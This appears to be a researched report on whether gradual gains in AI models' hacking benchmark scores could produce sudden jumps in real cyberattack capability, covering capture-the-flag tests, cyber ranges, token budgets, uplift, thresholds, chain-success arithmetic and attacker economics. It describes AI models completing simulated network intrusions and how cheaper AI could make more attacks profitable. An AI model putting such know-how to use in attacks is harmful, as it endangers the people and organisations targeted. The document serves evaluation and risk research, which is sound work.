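# Can small benchmark gains bring a large rise in real-world cyberattack capability?

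## Benchmarks, uplift and thresholds: what the terms mean

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into computer systems and use the access to gain something, such as stolen data or a ransom. AI companies and government institutes measure how much of this ability language models have, mostly by giving them hacking tasks and counting the successes. Scores usually rise gradually from one model to the next, but the harm a model can help cause may not rise in the same way. An attack on a company is a long series of steps that depend on each other. A model that can do most of them might be hardly more useful to a criminal than one that can do half, until models gain a missing ability that lets the whole attack succeed. It is also possible that no single ability is decisive, in which case harm would grow roughly in line with skill.

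In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reported test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. The model's lead on isolated hacking tasks was modest, and on many of them it did about as well as its leading rivals. But according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a whole company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. What these results imply for real attacks depends partly on the meaning of terms that people in the field use in more than one sense, especially "threshold".

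### Puzzles and simulated networks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators use to score and compare models. Some cyber benchmarks only test knowledge, for instance with multiple-choice questions. Others make the model work as an agent that runs commands, checks the results and tries again.

Many agent tests use capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained hacking puzzles in which a model must retrieve a string of characters, the "flag", hidden inside a deliberately weak system. This makes grading easy, because the model either retrieves the string or doesn't, but it also makes the task unlike a real break-in. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, points out that a CTF gives the model a definite objective, while a real intruder faces ambiguity. Models may also have seen published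 solutions during training, and developers equip their models with different tools, which makes scores hard to compare across companies. A test becomes saturated once the best models nearly always pass it. It then no longer separates them, and a real improvement can fail to show in their scores.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the American standards agency, describes ranges as a safe and legal place for people to practise and for companies to test products. Ranges appeal to AI evaluators because a model can attempt a whole attack on one. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model has to use what it learns on one machine on the next. The range is still easier than most real networks, because it has no active defenders and the model is not penalised for setting off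 alarms.

The company Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, sorts evaluations by how much of an operation they cover. In its undated working draft, *CyScenarioBench*, a task-level test covers one skill, a path-level test covers a sequence of steps along one route, and a campaign-level test covers a full simulated attack with several possible routes and plenty of friction. Irregular reports that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they must put tasks in order or recover from their own errors. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. The more natural reading is that, as long as these failures persist, the risk is overestimated because single-task tests don't detect them. When models stop failing in these ways, they become more capable of real attacks, but their task scores may barely change.

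Irregular calls combining skills in this way "orchestration". In a 2026 analysis of how people misuse its models, Anthropic found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

### Exploits and two kinds of chain

A vulnerability is a flaw in software. An exploit is working code or input that uses the flaw to do something the software's maker did not intend. *Exploit*, an entry by the engineers' association IEEE, describes it as the mechanism that turns a theoretical flaw into an attack. Finding a flaw and exploiting it take different skills, so a model that can do the first may be unable to do the second. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available.

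An exploit chain is a set of flaws that an attacker uses together because no single one would be enough. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 and found several chains of three or more flaws against mobile devices. Better protection had forced some attackers to add flaws to their chains, while others used fewer and settled for a lower level of access. The number of flaws an attacker must combine therefore depends partly on how well the target is defended, so a model that cannot combine flaws may fail against a well-protected phone but succeed against a neglected server.

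An attack chain is the sequence of stages from first entry, or the preparations for it, to the attacker's final objective. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-known seven-stage version drawn up by the defence company Lockheed Martin. The stages are studying the target, preparing the malicious code, delivering it, exploiting a flaw, installing the code, controlling it from outside, and carrying out the intended theft or damage. A whole exploit chain can fit inside one of these stages.

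Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, focus mainly on the bottleneck step, the stage whose difficulty or cost limits the whole attack. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months, and such demands have kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI is that it could make such stages easy and inexpensive. If they are right, the same gain in skill can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the stage. Halving the time for a stage that takes an afternoon changes little when another stage takes half a year.

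### Token budgets

Language models read and write text in fragments, or tokens, and an evaluator has to decide how many tokens a model may use in one attempt. This token budget is a measure of computing effort, and it moves scores a good deal. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular from March 2026, success rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used:

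success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and set of tasks, and each doubling of the token budget adds about *b* percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a little over four and a half doublings, or somewhat more than 5 points for each. The relation cannot hold indefinitely, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. An attacker could afford the larger budget, since AISI paid about $10 on average for an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens.

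A token budget can also create what looks like a sudden jump in capability. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model AISI tested finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have reported that none of these models could finish it.

The same caution applies to a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. A time horizon means very little without the success rate and the token budget. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success with 2.5 million tokens.

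### Two meanings of persistence

AI researchers call a model persistent if it keeps working on a long task, remembers what it has tried, recovers from failures and still has a plan after many hours. This report uses the term "long-horizon persistence" for this. AISI found that older models tended to stall because they lacked these abilities, so giving them more tokens mostly raised the cost.

Security specialists use "persistence" to mean an intruder's continued access to systems. MITRE D3FEND's *Persistence*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of security terms, defines it as keeping that access through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. This report uses "maintained access" for this meaning.

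Long-horizon persistence and maintained access can each occur without the other. A crude program with no intelligence can remain undetected in a neglected network for a year. Finishing a 20-hour simulation without defenders is good evidence that a model has long-horizon persistence, but almost no evidence that it could maintain access while people are looking for the intruder.

### Uplift: for whom, and compared with what?

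Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI model than with the best available alternative. Measuring it requires specifying the attacker and the alternative.

A model's uplift depends on what attackers would use without it. In an invented example, a criminal group breaks into 10% of its targets without AI, 40% with last year's model and 45% with this year's. The new model adds 35 percentage points if the group would otherwise have no AI, but only 5 if it could still use last year's model. Those 5 points are the marginal gain, the improvement from one model to the next. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, worry about companies that compare each model only with earlier AI. Such a company could approve many small increases without ever assessing the total. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling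 of Cybersecurity Risks*, avoid this by using a baseline in which attackers have little or no AI. But that baseline credits the newest model with help that anyone could already get elsewhere. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions, and a claim of "significant uplift" that doesn't state its baseline could rest on either.

Uplift also depends on the attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets people carry out attacks they could not manage before, from throughput uplift, which lets them attack faster or on a larger scale. Irregular makes a similar distinction across four groups. Novices leave planning and troubleshooting to the model and may become able to do something entirely new. Junior practitioners use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. Experts mostly gain speed, and state hacking teams mostly gain scale. A model that explains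 a well-known flaw could enable a novice to attack while teaching an expert nothing. But uplift does not necessarily shrink as skill grows. A model that could only find new flaws would help an expert more than a novice, because the expert would know how to use them.

For states, the alternatives to using a model include buying exploits. Charrier and colleagues attributed more of 2025's zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell hacking products to governments and other customers, than to traditional state espionage groups. A government gains less from a model that can write a working exploit if it could buy one instead.

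Limited experimental evidence suggests that uplift varies with skill. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) compared people who had AI chatbots with a control group who had none. On the easiest attack chain, access to AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technically trained participants. Most of the study's uplift estimates were not statistically significant, so this gap is suggestive at best. Uplift also depends on the tool. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) later gave the same challenges to newer models working as agents, which solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. Uplift estimates therefore go out of date when models change or when people find better ways to use existing ones.

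### Three things called a threshold

A score threshold is a test result that someone has chosen as significant, such as the first solved expert task or a 50% success rate. Evaluators can observe directly whether a model crosses it. The point at which a model does so depends on the test and the token budget, and AISI's increase from 5% to 30% could take a model past a threshold without any change in the model.

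A capability threshold is a level of ability that a company or government defines in advance and that triggers stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' thresholds centre on two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and completing an attack from start to finish without human help. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgement. The Forum thinks a single evaluation is unlikely to settle the matter, and Jackson and colleagues complain that the definitions use words like "meaningful" without quantifying them.

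A real-world threshold is a point at which actual attacks change in number, reach or severity. Barrett and colleagues model the risk with four factors: how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much harm a successful attack does. In the simplest case, expected harm is the product of the four. Doubling the number of attackers then raises expected harm as much as doubling their success rate, so an AI model could double expected harm without improving any single attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues for this kind of effect, in which AI lowers the cost of launching each additional attack and enables people who lacked the technical knowledge to carry out attacks.

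Crossing one of these thresholds does not mean crossing another. A model can pass a score threshold on CTFs and still fall short of a capability threshold because it cannot combine its skills. If a company decides that its model has crossed a capability threshold and restricts access to it, attacks may not change at all. Companies set capability thresholds so that they can notice an ability before criminals can use it.

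Attacks can also change without any model crossing a capability threshold. Jackson and colleagues fear that companies focus on spectacular new abilities and overlook gradual improvements in ordinary attacks, which could tip the balance against defenders sooner. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question how to weigh a little help for a great many novices against a lot of help for one attacker. Cheaper tokens also bring attacks that only a rich group could afford within reach of poorer ones, even though the model's score at any given token budget stays the same. AISI wrote in May 2026 that its evidence on the pace of progress does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, or how well the abilities it measured would carry over to real systems with defenders.

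## Theory: how steady gains in skill can produce sudden changes in outcome

Simple arithmetic can turn a steady gain in skill into a sudden change in outcome. Suppose that an attack has *n* steps, that the attacker must pass all of them, and that each goes right with probability *p*, whatever happened at the others. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then

P = pⁿ

The table uses a chain of 32 steps as an example, because AISI's cyber range The Last Ones has that many. It gives the chance P of completing the chain in one attempt, and the chance of completing it at least once in 10 or 100 attempts, which for *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ.

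| Success per step | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 85% | 0.6% | 5% | 42% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 29% | 97% |
| 95% | 19.4% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 52.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 72.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same gain in step reliability has a much larger effect near the bottom of the table, where reliability is already high. Going from 90% to 91% per step raises the chance of completing the chain in one attempt by 1.5 percentage points, while going from 98% to 99% raises it by 20 points. A test of single steps would show both as a gain of one percentage point.

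Repeated attempts move the steep part of the curve towards weaker models. With one attempt, a model needs a success rate of about 98% per step to have an even chance of succeeding overall. With 10 attempts it needs 92%, and with 100 it needs 86%. More attempts can make up for a weaker model, provided that the attempts are independent and a failed one doesn't alert the target.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how many steps a model can complete in a row. The length it completes with probability *s* is about ln *s* / ln *p*. For a 50% chance of success, that gives 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 138 at 99.5%, so halving the error rate doubles the length. A single-step benchmark, already close to saturation, would show a gain of half a percentage point.

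### A constant rate of failure

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, but time can stand in for steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays, and its half-life is the same thing as its 50% time horizon. For a task of length *t* and a horizon of *h*:

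success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Under this theory, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a model that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day ones. The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long. Ord tested the theory on data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task AI agents can complete, and found that its predicted curve fitted roughly as well as METR's own, which has one more adjustable number.

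In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents probably become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. The evidence came from a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which raises *t/h* in the formula to a power *k*. A *k* of 1 gives the constant rate, and a lower *k* gives a falling one. Estimates for AI models cluster around 0.6, and the estimate for humans is about 0.37.

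For attacks this revision matters a good deal. Applied to a 20-hour task, the two versions give these success rates:

| 50% horizon | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 0.4% | 9% |
| 5 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 10 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 20 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 71% | 63% |

With a constant failure rate, two doublings of the horizon take a model from almost never finishing the task to finishing it one time in four. With a falling rate, the weakest model in the table already finishes about one time in eleven, so the rise is much less sudden. METR's measurements in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) lie between these two cases. Models' 80% horizons are 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, compared with about 3 times for a constant rate and 6.6 times for a falling rate with *k* = 0.6.

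The flatter curve may instead come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant rate of failure. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such a mixture can produce exactly the same curve, so the curve cannot show how the risk of failure changes within a task. If the mixture is the explanation, both columns of the table are correct, but they describe different quantities. The average success rate over many different attacks would rise gently as models improve, while the chance of completing any particular attack would still rise steeply. An institute that tests models on one cyber range might then see a jump that would not appear in national crime figures.

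### The step that holds up the rest

Both formulas treat every step of an attack as equally hard. Suppose instead that a model passes 31 of the 32 steps 99% of the time and the remaining one only 1% of the time. It then completes the chain in 0.7% of attempts. Making the 31 easy steps perfect raises this to 1%. Raising the hard step to 50%, with the others unchanged, raises it to 37%. The model's average score per step goes up by about one point in the first case and one and a half in the second, so similar gains in the average can have very different effects on how often the attack succeeds.

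It also matters whether the chance of success at the hard step is tiny or zero. For repeated security assessments, *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) treats a very small chance as a practical barrier that a larger budget can overcome, and a zero chance as a ceiling that it cannot. In the example, a model with a 0.7% chance would have an even chance of at least one success after about 95 attempts. An evaluator who ran only ten usually couldn't distinguish it from a model with no chance, because the model with a 0.7% chance would fail all ten 93% of the time.

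Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find the bottleneck steps in real attacks. They derived seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware, denial-of-service and zero-day attacks, from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and Google's records of past incidents. Ten security experts at Google then estimated the resources that a Google security specialist of median skill, working without AI, would need to repeat each phase of 13 famous attacks, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry. Preparing the malicious code took 36% of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in 9 of the 13 attacks. Studying the target took 19% and was a bottleneck in 7.

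This definition of a bottleneck is weak, though, because it covers any phase that takes at least 10% of the resources. The attack chain has seven phases, so if the cost were spread evenly, each would take about 14% and all seven would count as bottlenecks. No single phase seems to hold up the whole attack, either. If AI made the most expensive phase free, an average attack would still cost 64% of what it did before, so attackers would save a useful amount but the cost would not collapse.

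The figures, however, assume a specialist who could complete every phase given enough time. A criminal group with nobody who can write an exploit can't complete that phase at all, unless it buys the result from someone else, so the 36% figure doesn't apply to it. An estimate based on Google's own staff won't show most barriers of this kind, because those staff can usually complete each phase.

To test a model against the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 unpublished challenges. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025, solved 11 of them: 6 of the 10 easiest, 4 of 28 at medium difficulty and 1 of 12 hard ones. They concluded that it could mainly help attackers work faster and at a larger scale. Models have since improved so much that the total is of historical interest, but the differences between skills are still informative. The model succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding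 detection and related skills, but only 6% at exploiting flaws. The researchers suggest that the first group of tasks may depend less on long sequences of exactly correct commands, which would be consistent with the chain formula. However, the bottleneck argument is about how much a model lowers the cost of each phase, which solve rates do not measure.

### When an attack pays

An attack that would work may still not be worth launching. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) expresses the attacker's expected payoff from one attack as

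payoff = P × V − C

where *V* is the value of success and *C* the cost of the attack. A rational attacker goes ahead only if the result is positive, which means that the chance of success must exceed *C/V*.

An attack's success rate may already rise steeply with skill at each step, and the attacker's need to profit adds a sharp threshold. In an invented example, success is worth $50,000 and an attempt costs $10,000, so the attack pays if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. For a chain of 32 steps, that requires a success rate of about 95.1% per step. A model at 95% loses the attacker about $300 per attempt, while a model at 96% earns about $3,500. If the cost of an attempt then falls to $100, the break-even success rate drops to 0.2%, or about 82% per step, so a price cut can have the same effect on profitability as a large gain in skill.

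*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula for criminals who attack many people at once: profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and developing the exploit. This formula explains why criminals neglect software with few users, even though it tends to be less well protected. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. If AI cuts the cost of finding flaws, many programs with few users could become worth attacking.

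They also point out that mistakes matter less to this kind of attacker. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value. In a long operation, by contrast, each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance of success falls with every added step. A model too unreliable for one long operation against a bank could therefore still be good enough for thousands of short ones against small targets.

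Well before language models, researchers at Microsoft argued that cost limits most attacks more than difficulty does. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of using a dog's name to get into its owner's bank account. This may occasionally work, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from those that take effort for each one, and only the first kind can reach millions of people. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to weaken this distinction by doing the work for each victim cheaply.

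There is evidence that the cost of developing exploits affects which flaws attackers use. Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, reasoned that this large fixed cost should make mass attackers adopt new flaws slowly, prefer easy ones, and use only one flaw per version of a program. Data on two million attack signatures supported all three predictions. Many usable flaws therefore go unused. If AI lowers the fixed cost, attackers might use them sooner without gaining any ability that experts lacked.

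The total number of attacks can grow smoothly even if each attack becomes profitable at a sharp threshold. When potential targets differ widely in value, each fall in cost makes a few more of them profitable. A surge requires many targets with nearly the same break-even point, for instance thousands of small companies that run similar software and could pay similar ransoms.

### The debate over emergent abilities

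AI researchers have argued for years about sudden jumps in ability, though mostly not in the context of cyberattacks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of their examples, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when scores rose sharply. Wei and his colleagues listed dozens of such cases and argued that nobody could have predicted them from the results of smaller models.

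Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. Their explanation follows the chain formula, with the digits of an answer in place of the steps of an attack. If a five-digit answer earns a mark only when every digit is right, steady progress on single digits looks like a jump. When they counted the errors in GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the jump disappeared. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They added that language models might still have emergent abilities, and that their criticism applied to the ones researchers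 had claimed so far.

The 2022 paper had partly anticipated this. Wei and colleagues conceded that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual progress, but called this an incomplete explanation because jumps also appeared on tests where a model only chooses among given answers. Jason Wei later replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He wrote that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that 37 is of little use even if it is closer than another wrong answer. He argued that a smoother score would matter if it let researchers predict the jump, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it did.

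Wei's argument is stronger for the outcome of a cyberattack. A criminal who gets through 31 of 32 steps and is then locked out usually collects no ransom. Partial credit would smooth the evaluator's graph without changing what happened to the victim. However, an intruder may copy valuable data long before the final step, so the all-or-nothing description fits extortion better than espionage. It also fits a single victim better than a whole country, because outcomes across thousands of attempted attacks form a success rate, which can climb steeply without a true jump.

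The mirage argument is more useful for forecasting. If progress on single steps is smooth, evaluators who record how far each attempt gets could anticipate the first completed attack. They would also need to run enough attempts. A model that completes a simulated attack 3.4% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 71% of the time, so zero completions in ten attempts does not establish that the model lacks the ability. Small samples also made the smaller versions of GPT-3 look incapable of arithmetic.

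*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on problems with several steps. A trend fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' performance on every intermediate step but not on the last step, which in one set of problems was only a simple division. The suggested explanation is that errors build up over the steps. Forecasts of completed attacks based on scores for individual steps could be wrong for the same reason.

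Later work has also found jumps that smoother scoring doesn't remove. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the mirage argument was incomplete, because published results still showed jumps even with continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and compared their test results with their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Performance on two large sets of exam questions began to rise only when the loss fell below a certain point, even when the researchers scored the probability a model gave to the correct answer.

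Training the same kind of model repeatedly from different random starting points suggests an explanation that reconciles much of this evidence. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that some runs learn a skill and others do not, and that the share of successful runs may rise smoothly with model size even where a single series of models shows a leap. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs at each of five model sizes. In each run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply within a short stretch of training. The timing differed between runs, but the jump came earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with the model learning which earlier parts of a text to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a version saved just before the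 jump gave that version most of the skill.

A model could therefore improve smoothly on average while gaining particular skills suddenly. In hacking, a new version might gain a skill that its predecessor showed no sign of, with hardly any change in its overall score. But the evidence comes from very small models doing tasks such as continuing a repeated pattern. Combining several software flaws takes many skills, and if models learn those at different times, their ability to combine flaws could still improve gradually.

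### Where the formulas go wrong

The chain formula assumes that each step is as easy inside a long attack as it is alone. Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but among those that answered without first reasoning in writing, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 rounds. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier rounds, models made more mistakes, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. A score on isolated steps is therefore likely to overstate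 how well a model would do in a long operation.

The formula treats every error as final, so it underestimates a model that can recover from mistakes. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time at first but can notice and repair some of its failures. If it repairs half of them, it passes 95% of the steps. If it repairs 80%, it passes 98%, and if it repairs 90%, it passes 99%. Its chance of completing a 32-step chain rises from 3% without repairs to 19%, 52% and 72% respectively, although its skill at a first try has not changed. Long-horizon persistence may therefore be the best candidate for a decisive ability, and even a gradual improvement in it can have a sudden effect. These gains depend on failures being repairable, however. When defenders are present, a failed step can raise an alarm, and the attacker may get no second try.

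The bottleneck argument is also weaker when attackers have alternative routes, because a step holds up an attack only if the attacker can't go round it. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) analyses this choice mathematically for attackers and defenders in future mobile networks. A new route is worth developing when it costs less than the extra gain it brings. Better defences on the familiar routes drive ordinary attackers away, but they also make a new route more valuable to the capable attackers who remain. AI can make such routes easier to find. An AI model that is poor at the usual bottleneck step might therefore still help an attacker avoid it.

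When failures share a cause, a model can complete long attacks more often than the chain formula predicts, but it gains less from repeated attempts. For example, a model might pass 90% of steps on average because it passes every step on nine networks in ten and none on the tenth. It then completes a 32-step attack 90% of the time, while the chain formula gives 3%. Retrying doesn't help it, because it always succeeds on the nine easy networks and always fails on the hard one. An evaluator who has only the average step score cannot distinguish this model from one that makes random errors on every network.

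Real sets of problems fall between these extremes. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) applies the formula above for repeated attempts to each problem separately, then averages the results. Hard problems soon account for most of the remaining failures, so the average improves much more slowly than any single problem does. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates that each halving of the remaining failures adds a fixed number of attempts for a single problem with independent attempts, but multiplies the total number needed for a mixture with many hard problems. AISI's finding that success rises with the logarithm of the token budget looks similar, although the extra tokens there went into longer attempts, not more attempts. The columns for 10 and 100 attempts in the first table are best read as upper limits on how much repetition can help an attacker whose attempts tend to fail for the same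 reasons.

### What each account predicts

If offensive skill is continuous and no step is special, progress through an attack should give early warning. The average number of steps completed should rise from one model release to the next before any model completes the whole attack, and failures should be spread across the steps. Larger token budgets and more attempts should lead to an earlier first completion. A small gain in skill should matter most once models already get through most steps, and it shouldn't matter much which skill improved.

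If discrete gates caused the jump instead, attempts by different models would stop at the same step, and more attempts or tokens would not get them past it. Scores on other skills could rise for a year with no effect on completed attacks. Then one model would pass the gate and immediately finish several later steps, because it could already do them. Evaluators can check for this by giving a stuck model the result of the step it failed. If the model then completes the rest, that step was a gate; if it soon fails at another step, the difficulty was spread along the chain. The two explanations are hardest to tell apart when evaluators publish only completion rates, because both predict a long run of zeros followed by a rise.

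If attacks increase when they become cheap enough to be worthwhile, the increase need not coincide with any change in ability. It would follow a fall in prices, or a cheap model catching up with an expensive one, possibly months after evaluators first recorded the skill. Most of the new attacks would use familiar techniques against victims who had not been worth the trouble before. Better defences could delay or prevent the increase even while models' benchmark scores continued to rise, because they raise the cost of an attack and lower its chance of success.

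## Capture-the-flag tests and task-length trends

Isolated hacking tasks provide the longest record of how AI models' offensive skill has changed. AISI has tested models on them since 2023 and compares old and new models on a common set. On average, models have improved fairly steadily, but success on the hardest tasks rose from zero to well over half in about a year. The best models now pass AISI's longest tasks so reliably that the suite can barely measure further progress.

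### How AISI sets and times its tasks

AISI's suite had 96 isolated tasks in July 2026. They cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the make-up of the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons with older models:

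| Tier | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The expert tier has only eight tasks, so a model that goes from never solving one of them to always solving it gains 12.5 percentage points in that tier but only 1.4 points on the whole set.

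AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of how long the rest would take, which could be too high or too low. A long task may need patience more than rare knowledge, so longer tasks are not always harder. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, yet easily complete some that people find hard.

To measure trends, AISI gives a model 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold, the software through which a model runs commands and uses tools. This keeps results comparable over time but lowers the scores. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that after two weeks of work on the scaffold, the same model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and the model needed about 13% as many tokens as before to reach 25% success. An attacker could make similar improvements.

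### From success rates to a time horizon

To turn success rates into a time horizon, AISI fits a logistic curve, following METR's method. In its simplest form, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β × log₂(*h* / *t*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success the left side is about 1.39, so

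80% horizon = *h* / 2^(1.39/β)

A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 80 minutes and a β of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, the same as AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would also complete about 17% of tasks that take an expert eight hours, so a short 80% horizon doesn't mean that long tasks are out of reach. Unlike the half-life model, this curve doesn't require an assumption about when in a task failures occur.

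An 80% success rate is probably an average across tasks with different odds, not a four-in-five chance on every attempt. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and 228 software tasks. If repeated attempts had been independent, one model's attempts at one task would all have succeeded or all have failed in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. A model at its 50% horizon therefore tends to solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, which makes retrying a failed attack less useful.

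### How fast the horizon has grown

The best models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice tasks in late 2023 and half of them two years later. The 50% horizon rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour in mid-2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling about every eight months. It described this as an upper bound on the doubling time, so growth could have been faster. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. That estimate depends on only a few models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out.

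Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, applied METR's method to a different set of 291 hacking tasks, and ten professional security experts took part. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026. The table compares the estimates and shows the yearly growth each doubling time implies.

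| Estimate | Models released since | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, longer period | 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, recent period | 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks, as analysed by AISI | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

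The estimates of 8 months and 4.7 months cover different periods, so the drop between them doesn't necessarily mean that growth accelerated sharply between November and February. The first goes back to early 2023, while the second starts in late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. AISI had also based the first estimate entirely on experts' guesses about how long the tasks take. Lyptus found a similar difference between longer and shorter periods within a single study. These results suggest that growth sped up in 2024, a year or more before AISI revised its estimate.

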